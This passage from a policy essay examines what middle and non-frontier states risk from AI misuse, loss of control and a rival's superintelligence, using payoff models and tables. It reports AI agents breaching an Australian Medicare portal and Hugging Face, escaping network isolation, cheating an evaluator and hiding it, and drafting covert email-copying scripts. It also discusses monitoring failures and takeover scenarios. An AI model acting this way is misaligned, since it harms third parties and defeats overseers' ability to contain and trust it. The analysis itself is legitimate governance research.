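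European officials and politicians objected. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Gabriel Attal, a former French prime minister, said that "the AI wars have started". The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* called the suspension the "kill switch" made real and compared it with Adobe's 2019 suspension of services in Venezuela, which followed an American executive order. The Commission raised the matter with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

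The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations. ENISA did not receive it until September, and then only for defensive use and without the newer Mythos 5.1. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), citing an unnamed source, adds that Britain's AISI did not get 5.1 either, although it had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original.

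OpenAI gave some foreign agencies access sooner. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with stronger safeguards, because it had rated the model's cyber abilities "critical", its own highest level. UNN's *OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra* reports that corporate customers in a vetted programme got it first. ENISA was testing Astra within a week. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November 2026, lists ENISA, NATO and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland as users of the company's cyber models, and says that a Ukrainian ministry uses its Daybreak tool to protect civilian infrastructure.

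### Exposed and shut out

Limits on who may use a model work only where the provider controls the model. In June 2026 a European hospital's security team could not use Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, while anyone, including whoever might attack the hospital, could download GLM-5.2. A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that the American order applied to nationality and not to threat, so it shut out French and British defenders but did nothing about a cybercriminal who happened to be American. Nor did it treat all defenders alike. In Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, The Next Web reported that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept their access to Mythos Preview while ENISA was cut off. (ENISA was still negotiating, so it probably lost an offer and not a working tool.)

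AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. A defender without access loses this time. ENISA got Mythos 5 on about 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. How much preparation time remained by then depends on how soon comparable models spread, for which there are two forecasts besides AISI's measured lag. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards, and ENISA expected in July that open-weight models might catch up in 9 to 12 months, according to CISO Community (2026).

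| Assumption | Comparable models spread | Time left to ENISA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open models trail Mythos Preview by 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 | None to 2 months |
| Other companies catch up 6 to 12 months after June | December 2026 to June 2027 | 3 to 9 months |
| Open models catch up 9 to 12 months after July | April to July 2027 | 7 to 10 months |

Kimi K3's results in August make the earliest of these dates look wrong, and ENISA had other public models to work with in the meantime. Still, under any of these assumptions, the delay used up much of the time ENISA could have had.

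States with no access of their own still benefit from other people's repairs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and whoever installs the resulting updates is safer. But Anthropic picks organisations whose failure would be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The tax system of a country of eight million could never meet that standard, and a foreign software company has no reason to inspect it. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools, but had admitted only about 200 after the June expansion.

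Access also creates dependence. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to watch for misuse, so a foreign company may hold a record of a government's weak points. It plans to let customers run this monitoring on their own systems. The November version of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that security teams can now apply for advanced cyber abilities through a verification programme, a much broader route than an invitation to Glasswing. Applicants still need the company's approval, and events in June showed that Washington can override that approval.

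### A cap, limits on use, or guaranteed access

A training cap cannot remove existing models, but it would stop most developers who are behind from catching up. Training a Mythos-class model almost certainly takes far more than the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues would allow, so open-weight developers could not train one until better methods reduced the computation needed. A cap agreed today could therefore hold freely available tools near the level of Kimi K3 while vetted defenders kept something stronger, as long as no company published the better models it already had.

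This advantage disappears once comparable models are public, which the dates in the table suggest could happen before governments finish negotiating. A cap agreed after that would only prevent the next jump in capability, so for misuse, its date matters at least as much as its level.

The case for acting anyway is that slower progress at the frontier would give defenders more time to verify and repair flaws, the work Anthropic now calls the bottleneck in cybersecurity. The case is stronger in biology, because defenders can't update human bodies as they update software, and a country with early access to a model would still have to develop, make and distribute vaccines. In the longer term, Miotti expects better algorithms and chips to shrink the resources needed for superintelligence until terrorists could build it, so he wants a prohibition while data centres are still large enough to monitor.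 He argues that export controls and tests before release are far from adequate against that danger.

The main reply is that access to AI models for defence is already producing results without a treaty. By OpenAI's account, ENISA used its models to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and vendors have fixed all four. ENISA and CERT-EU reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models, and the maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. Poland's cyber emergency team found six flaws in a widely used router system, and the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. OpenAI chose these examples to promote its product, and they don't show how many flaws the models missed, but the confirmed repairs are real. Access is also getting cheaper. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text), and Mythos 5.2 starts at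 $8.

This reply also relies on safeguards, for which the evidence is more mixed. Anthropic says that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal way around its protections, but that someone probably will eventually. It says its layered defences are meant to make such a bypass expensive and quick to detect. Safeguards of this kind protect a non-frontier state only against attackers who use a closed model, so they would have to come with rules on open release.

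The bystander calculation shows what is at stake between a cap and these alternatives. Let *M* be the expected loss from misuse that a state would suffer in a race but not under a cap. It then prefers the cap whenever

*C* > [0.85(1 − *W*) − *q* − *M*] / 0.15

With *W* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.5, an *M* of 0.05 lowers the threshold from 1.2 to about 0.9. If good safeguards and defensive access prevent four-fifths of that loss, the threshold returns to about 1.1 and misuse hardly affects the choice. If they work only half the time, because a foreign government might switch them off, the threshold is 1.0. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the argument for access depends on how reliably that access is guaranteed.

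That guarantee is hard to get. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces, but admits this would be tough to secure. In a July 2026 action plan published by the Council of the EU, the European Commission called advanced cyber capabilities a critical asset and acknowledged that developers outside the EU build most of the frontier ones. The Commission is now working with ENISA on a blueprint for structured access, and plans to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

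For Poland or Germany, whose agencies already have these tools, misuse alone is probably a weak reason to give up the benefits of more capable models. A state that no developer has given access has a stronger reason to want a cap, since it faces the same downloadable models with less help. A limit on training would slow its attackers, and the state would not have to pass anyone's vetting to benefit.

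## Loss of control: exposure without a say

A government worried about misuse can repair its own systems, hire security staff and bargain for access to better models. It can do far less about loss of control, because the danger starts inside a company in another country, often before that company has anything to sell. The company decides whether to train a model, how to test it and how tightly to seal off the test, and its home government may attach conditions. Other governments have no part in these decisions and usually do not know that a test is going on.

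These states also cannot opt out of the risk. A state can keep a foreign AI product out of its ministries and hospitals, but that does not protect it from an agent that a developer is testing abroad. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the most severe intrusion the company has traced to its models mainly to a research model used only internally. Another country's rules on AI products could not have applied to that model, because it was not a product.

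Few governments could judge the danger of a frontier model even if its developer gave them access. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its forty members. According to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, the panel warned in a preliminary report of July 2026 that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and so depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit.

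### Accidents and losses that nobody can reverse

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, restrict or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This covers both an agent that spends a weekend loose in one company's network and a superintelligence that nobody can ever switch off, and these call for different limits.

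A local accident has a victim and an end, and somebody can usually pay for the harm. Operators shut the system down, engineers fix the flaw, a court may award damages, and other developers can learn from it. Such harms are well handled by prompt notification, standards for isolating tests, outside evaluation and liability. A training cap is a poor remedy because existing models caused the accidents of 2026, and a cap would leave those models in place.

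After an irreversible, worldwide loss of control, nobody would have the power to investigate or compensate, and there would be no second attempt. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence might replace today's international anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy that it heads. If the superintelligence escaped control, it might head the hierarchy itself. Measures against this have to work before it first happens, and a limit on training is one of the few that could. But governments would have to act on a forecast, without past cases to guide them.

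Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in November that loss-of-control events, so far confined to cyberspace, could easily happen in financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A market crash caused this way would hurt many countries that had no connection with the developer, but they would recover. It would justify strict rules on where AI agents may operate, but not, on its own, a lasting worldwide cap on training.

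Much therefore turns on whether local accidents are early forms of the irreversible kind or a separate and more ordinary problem.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had set the agent to research public spending on medicines. When the site blocked access to some information, the agent got around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It read program files and settings that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

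Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and messages, released by a minister in November, to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August in a review of past runs. On 10 September it emailed an Australian government inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and started checking it after the weekend. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

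In Australian time, 83 days passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and for at least 29 it knew but did not tell the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay in telling the government to "validating and investigating the facts". Australia is now considering a legal duty to report, which would shorten only that delay. Detecting breaches sooner would require developers to watch their agents closely while they run.

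Australia could not have closed the gap alone. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

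The incident was also difficult to investigate. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, is helping with a forensic inquiry. It can examine the Australian server, but OpenAI has the model and the records of the run. In September, ministers knew of three other websites the agents might have visited, and Marles said contact with them appeared "entirely normal". By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five government websites. According to the November timeline, before it turned to Medicare, the agent tried and failed to get non-public health data from one of the three sites known in September.

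In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was checking about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases, using around 7,000 dedicated GPUs at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. By the earlier calculation, that is over half the number of GPUs needed to reach California's frontier threshold in a hundred days. Most states could not repeat such a search even if they had the records. They also have to take a company's word when it reports finding no cases. Anthropic told the hearing that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no Australian cases, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

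Australia's remedy was an apology. A task force is examining whether anyone committed a crime and whether Australian law is suited to such cases, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites, which would leave them paying for part of the precautions.

Still, the company's conduct improved quickly. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Australia is a rich American ally whose prime minister could complain to Altman in person. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with misaligned agents, and some of their governments would probably find it harder to get an executive to visit and apologise.

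### Hugging Face and the British tests

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models and data shared by developers around the world. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its side on 19 July and disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and their activity extended to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

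Hugging Face learned what had happened much sooner than Australia did, and it had its own engineers to work out the rest. Even so, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had to ask OpenAI publicly on 25 July to release the agents' records, as The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI’s AI agents go ‘rogue’?* (2026) recounts. Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research published a review in August.

The official inquiries are all American. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. The attorney general of Montana probably has a better chance of obtaining OpenAI's internal documents than most national governments do. Foreign governments can read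 what these inquiries publish but can't choose the questions.

Nguyen and colleagues also warn that investigators who focus on "rogue" agents may help the company's defence, since managers designed the conditions in which the agents worked. This warning is useful to foreign governments too, because a government that asks only for a log of the agent's actions will not find out who approved the test or what the company knew about its weaknesses.

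Britain is in a different position because it runs its own tests. The 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded came from ten of 122 evaluation runs, or about one in twelve. That rate may not hold in ordinary use, and none of the actions led to a permanent escape. But the British government did not have to wait for an email, because it learned of the behaviour from its own staff.

Few non-frontier states have an institute comparable to AISI, and even AISI can test only the models that developers agree to share. It did not get Mythos 5.1. It also has no power to stop a training run in California, whatever its tests show.

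### The UN panel's brief

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident. The accompanying summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, says that between May and July the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Nobody directed the individual steps.

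The brief distinguishes two kinds of AI failure. In the first, a system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the request, which happens less often as systems become more competent. In the second, misalignment, a capable system consistently acts toward a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. Greater competence does not fix misalignment and can make it worse, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the passage at length. The panel classifies the Hugging Face incident as misalignment. It also found that several safeguards, including network isolation and monitoring, had failed together.

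Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long linked loss of control to three conditions. The system's goal is misaligned, the system is able enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity failed. It worries more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, so safeguards designed today may fail once agents can plan around them.

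The panel's most relevant findings for states outside the race are that AI failures can cross national borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The panel raises the possibility that AI safety is becoming a question of "collective security", and no longer only of how companies are run. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It reviews methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but makes no recommendations, so it does not endorse a cap.

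Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think that the panel misread the case. In their view, the system did what its builders had set it up to do, because the builders gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak. They object to treating the agents' written reasoning as evidence of motive, because such text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context. They hold that corporate liability already justifies action, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe.

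A hacked agency suffers the same harm whether or not the AI agent had a motive, but the question matters for predicting future cases. If carelessness explains everything, better engineering should make such events rarer even as models improve. But engineering may not keep up if the panel is right that more capable systems get better at finding loopholes and hiding their actions.

Liability is also weakest where a non-frontier state would need it most. The panel lists difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. A foreign government would face all of these, probably in an American court, and would have no court to go to after an irreversible loss of control.

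### Whether every state has the same interest in a cap

Some argue that the danger of losing control of AI unites all states. Misuse benefits its perpetrators, and a superintelligence that obeys its owners benefits them, but if AI systems escape everyone's control, the United States and China lose along with Kenya and Australia. Rendall and colleagues describe a race "that all humanity could lose", and they use this point to urge the United States to show restraint for its own sake.

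The payoffs used earlier allow a test of this claim. Let *r* be the risk that a race ends in lost control, which stood at 15 percent in most of the earlier calculations. A state that cannot win then prefers a cap whenever

*r* > (1 − *W* − *q*) / (1 − *W* + *C*)

As before, *W* is the winner's advantage, *q* the value of a world without superintelligence and *C* the cost of catastrophe. For a front-runner with a chance *P* of winning, the condition is the same except that 1 − (1 − *P*)*W* replaces 1 − *W* in both places. If loss of control were the only thing at stake, *W* would be zero and the two conditions would be identical, so frontier and non-frontier states would want a cap at the same level of risk. The table shows this level for each group when *q* is 0.5 and *P* is 70 percent.

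| Cost of catastrophe *C* | Either state, *W* = 0 | Bystander, *W* = 0.2 | Front-runner, *W* = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16.7% | 10.7% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Once there is a prize, the front-runner tolerates about 50% more risk than the bystander. But the risk each tolerates falls quickly as the catastrophe gets worse, and at *C* = 100 the two differ by only about 0.1 percentage points. The claim of a shared interest is therefore strongest for extinction and weaker for a disaster that humanity would survive, where the prize still matters a lot.

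The claim also requires governments to agree on *r*, which is difficult. The UN panel reports that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible, that others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. A government that accepts the 5 percent median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would want a cap in the last two rows of the table, whatever its position in the race. A government that puts the risk at 0.1 percent would not want a cap in any row. Supporters of a cap can answer that an estimate that low requires great confidence, and that nobody has grounds for such confidence about machines that do not yet exist. The sceptics' best reply is that the same reasoning would justify banning almost any new technology that someone can imagine causing extinction.

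The governments that decide whether to allow frontier training are also the most likely to consider loss of control improbable. They hear from their own developers, who believe they can control what they build, and they can assume they would stop in time. A state without frontier AI has to judge every developer from outside. The two kinds of state may agree on how bad loss of control would be and still disagree about whether to allow the next training run.

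Also, no agreed test shows when a system is close to escaping control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, still lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research topic. Without a test, negotiators would have to guess where to set a cap, and a state asked to give up the benefits of larger models could fairly ask how the number was chosen. Advocates reply that ignorance is a reason to set the limit low. In its July report, the UN panel called this an "evidence dilemma", because proof may arrive too late to act on. The missing test is a bigger problem for lifting the cap, because somebody would have to certify that control had become reliable. If only American and Chinese experts could do so, the other states would again depend on assurances from the two countries with the most to gain.

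The most practical objection to a cap is that lesser measures may be enough. OpenAI took 83 days to report the Medicare breach and two days to report the later one in New South Wales, and no treaty forced it to report faster. In September it announced a system for disclosing incidents and published six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (The Indian Express, *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*). In November it disclosed a near miss in which an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly but never ran them. Aviation became safer partly through reports of this kind. A non-frontier government can ask for reporting and outside evaluation now without giving up anything in return. Incident reporting between states is less advanced, since the channel that Washington proposed to Beijing in September would be little more than an open line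 between two officials (Yang 2026, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*).

Supporters of a cap have a strong answer about evaluation, because the Hugging Face agents escaped during one. Someone has to build and run a dangerous model to test it, and the test is only as safe as its containment. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, said that aviation and medical practices "may not be enough" as agents become harder to monitor. Those fields also learned from accidents that left people alive to investigate them. OpenAI was unsure why its agent had written the email scripts, and suspected a side effect of training meant to make models safer. A reporting system can spread news of such behaviour while its cause remains unknown.

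Partial success could even split the coalition. Suppose that *C* is 10, *W* is 0.2, and evaluation and reporting cut the risk of a race from 5 percent to 3.5 percent. The front-runner, which wants a cap only above 4 percent, would prefer to continue. The bystander, whose threshold is 2.8 percent, would still want a cap but would have lost its most important partner. If the measures cut the risk to 2 percent, neither would want a cap. A non-frontier government cannot independently tell which case it is in unless it can see the evaluations. The 22 countries that declared in September that AI must remain under human control also saw a need for an independent supervisory body, which could in principle examine the evaluations on their behalf.

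## Superintelligence held by another state

Evaluations and incident reports can show whether a developer controls its AI systems. If an American or Chinese developer passed every test and had a superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted, nobody would need to fear losing control of it. But every state that did not own it would stay independent only if the owners allowed it.

Progress in preventing loss of control may make this danger worse. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that if a takeover by misaligned AI turned out to be unrealistic, somebody might become more likely to use advanced AI to dominate others. (By AGI, artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that at least equals the best humans in every cognitive field.) They list five catastrophic risks, and making AI do what its makers intend removes only the risk of takeover.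 The other four are domination by whoever controls the system, a war to stop a rival from getting it, a cascade of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual, voluntary transfer of power to machines.

The owners might gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines this as a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt his definition. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, require that the holder be able to get its way by every form of power and also to keep that position indefinitely. Both definitions measure the lead against all other states, including nuclear-armed rivals, so dominating one mid-sized country would take a much smaller lead.

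### From automated research to a decisive lead

AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Conjecture, gives the most explicit account of how a state might come to hold superintelligence. It assumes that no international agreement prevents the development of dangerous AI and focuses on scenarios of rapid progress.

AI Scenarios argues that once AI systems automate the main bottlenecks in AI research, a country's strategic position depends on how good its strongest AI is at improving AI. The leader has the best automated researchers, so its AI improves fastest and its lead keeps growing.

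Automation alone does not guarantee a growing lead. If two developers are six months apart and the ability of their systems doubles every six months, the leader stays exactly one doubling ahead. Suppose instead that each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before (6 months, 4.8 months, 3.8 months and so on). Two years after the leader started, it has completed seven doublings and its rival four, so its lead has grown from twofold to roughly eightfold. The argument for a growing lead therefore holds only if research speeds up with each generation of AI by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

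Next, the leader turns its research ability into military power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists what proponents of this view expect, including new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that could disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that superintelligence would be more than another weapon because it would speed up all later military innovation. They compare its sole owner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

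AI Scenarios describes three ways such a race could end. One superpower may win and dominate the world permanently. A superpower may lose control of its AI, and humanity may die out or permanently lose power. Or a superpower that believes it is losing may attack the leader's AI programme and start a major war. The attack is likely only if the trailing superpower can tell that it is behind, either because progress is predictable or because the leader fails to hide its work. Secrecy therefore makes an attack less likely, but it also prevents every other state from knowing how far the race has gone.

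This argument is conditional on there being no international cooperation, so it can't show that cooperation would fail, and the same researchers have since proposed a coalition agreement to stop the race. Whether governments are racing is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. According to Segal, the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Those figures suggest a contest between companies more than a national project, although President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

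Slower progress would not necessarily reassure non-frontier states either. If AI stops improving before it can automate research, AI Scenarios finds the future harder to predict but still expects trouble for middle powers. Companies based in the superpowers could automate large parts of the middle powers' economies, and middle-power governments would then lose diplomatic leverage.

### The Vassal's Wager

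AI Scenarios concludes that middle powers can neither win such a race nor stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but AI Scenarios expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. A nuclear-armed middle power could threaten to retaliate against dangerous AI research, but it would struggle to say exactly which research would trigger a response, and a nuclear response can't be scaled down.

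That leaves what AI Scenarios calls the Vassal's Wager, in which a state allies with one superpower and hopes it wins. This works only if the patron develops overwhelming AI first, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rivals, and then chooses to respect its ally's sovereignty. By that point the ally would have no recourse if the patron chose otherwise.

A state can estimate its chances by multiplying the probabilities, if each one assumes that the earlier steps went well. The table excludes the risk of war. Its second row uses the 70 percent chance of winning and the 85 percent chance of keeping control from the earlier game, along with an 80 percent chance that the patron respects its ally. All the numbers are illustrative.

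| Patron | Wins | Keeps control | Respects its ally | Wager pays off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong leader, optimistic view | 90% | 95% | 95% | 81% |
| Probable leader | 70% | 85% | 80% | 48% |
| Evenly matched | 50% | 85% | 80% | 34% |
| Laggard | 30% | 85% | 80% | 20% |

Together, the numbers in the second row give the wager a 48 percent chance of success, though none looks alarming on its own. A 10 percent chance of a major war would reduce the chance of success to 43 percent.

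These figures give an allied state poor odds, but a neutral state faces the same race without a patron. Suppose that the winner, whichever side it is, would respect a neutral state's sovereignty with a probability of 50 percent, and would respect the sovereignty of a state allied with its defeated rival with a probability of only 20 percent. A neutral state would then keep its sovereignty in 42.5 percent of cases. An ally of the probable leader would keep it in 53 percent, including the few cases in which the other side wins but respects it. An ally of the laggard would keep it in only 32 percent. With these numbers, an alliance helps only if the patron is more likely to win than its rival.

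The wager may be a poor one even if it is the best choice available in a race. Its weakness is an argument for stopping the race, but it doesn't show that any particular state would be better off leaving its alliance.

The probabilities also depend on one another, because the fast progress that could make a lead overwhelming also leaves the least time to develop methods of control. An ally that raises its patron's odds of winning by encouraging it to hurry may lower the odds that the superintelligence can be controlled.

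### Whether an ally would be safe

Forethought accepts much of this danger but recommends helping the United States. In *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, Tom Davidson, who wrote the plan, has in mind liberal democracies with influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He argues that Washington needs these countries because nobody knows whether America or China will develop superintelligence first. He thinks they should help Washington and, in return, secure continued access to frontier AI and new technologies, including military ones. The question here is whether an ally that got such a deal would be safe.

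Forethought expects the United States to dominate by default, perhaps producing 99 percent of the world's GDP. It offers that figure as an example and does not derive it. The United States now produces roughly a quarter of the world's GDP, or one dollar for every three produced elsewhere. To produce 99 dollars for every one, its output relative to the rest of the world's would have to rise about 300-fold.

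It also gives reasons the gap might stay much smaller. AI creates economic value only when combined with factories, physical labour, experts' know-how, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. Companies that sell general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the gains, and competition may push AI companies' prices down. If so, much of the new wealth would go to people in other countries.

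This optimistic case depends on continued access, which the American government can withdraw even from allies, as its June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. Forethought hopes that heavy use of American AI will make it costly for companies to cut a country off, while AI Scenarios argues that the same dependence would weaken the country. Both could be right at different times. A company that needs more customers has reason to lobby for its foreign users, but their business did not prevent the June order, and a government far ahead of the rest of the world would have less need to listen to the company.

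The United Arab Emirates shows what an ally can get while its patron still needs it. Chatham House reports that Abu Dhabi gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI and huge investment in infrastructure. It used its capital, energy and location to win concessions, and Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That description is fair today, but Abu Dhabi is also betting on how it will be treated later, when the United States might no longer need foreign capital or energy.

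Many states could not get even this far. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, considers a world in which Washington and Beijing share frontier AI only with trusted partners. Middle powers then "must pick a patron to stay in the game", and have to show that they are indispensable and can prevent leaks. Low-income countries have very little to offer. If the superpowers instead sell AI more as they would oil, a country with a good source of revenue can buy from both, much as India has tried to stay on good terms with both. Leicht's hardest case is a mixed world, in which America guards its best models and China sells cheaper ones freely. A state that chose China for the price could regret it if the guarded models became essential to its security.

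Forethought also worries about dependence on American politics. If the United States dominated the world and its political system then failed, the failure would be global. Even in its plan for allies, Forethought says middle powers should first demand a pause or slowdown if they see the United States heading for total dominance. It admits that Washington may refuse and that a pause would only postpone superintelligence.

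### Doubts about a decisive advantage

All of this assumes that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels and suggest that dominance may require a wide gap, for example level 30 against level 15, and that a lead that large may be hard to gain. Advocates of racing seem to expect instead that some level will dominate every level below it, including the one just beneath.

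Improving the best models may take more and more computing power for each gain, so followers can catch up more easily than leaders can advance. Followers can also train on the outputs of the leader's model or steal the model itself. On a five-level scale of security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at levels 2 to 3, while only level 5 would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A rival can also sabotage or bomb data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could open a wide gap, but it would also make the owner more likely to lose control, in which case no human would hold the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider none of these points conclusive, and lower their estimate of the gains from racing only modestly.

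Most of these obstacles protect the leader's main rival much better than they protect anyone else. China or the United States may be able to steal the other's model and has the chips to run and improve it, while Kenya and Chile lack the chips. A race could therefore end with two superpowers close together and everyone else far behind. Neither superpower would have a decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense, but each could coerce most other states. Those states might play one power off against the other, as they did in the Cold War, which would leave them freer than they would be under a single dominant power. The gap would also matter less if open-weight models stayed only months behind the leading ones, at least for countries with enough chips to run them.

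Nuclear weapons are the other main reason for doubt. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence limits how far even technologically powerful states can impose their preferences on weaker adversaries. According to a summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do enormous damage to the United States if only 5 percent of it survived a first strike. Rendall and colleagues cite a similar argument by the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise an arsenal, even attempts devised by a superintelligence.

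Pimpale (2026) makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to find its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos, prevent a launch on warning, shoot down whatever survives and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks cost has been the main obstacle. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so a rival can add missiles for less than it costs to stop them. If AI did most of the design and engineering, the state leading in AI might build thousands of interceptors in space and satellites that can detect submarines. Pimpale expects costs to fall perhaps tenfold by the mid-2030s.

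Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold fall in costs is thin. He cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by only a half to two-thirds. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by about 70 to 80 percent. He does expect components to become much cheaper, and savings to be greater in defence, where prices include more paperwork. But in his own example, a tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's.

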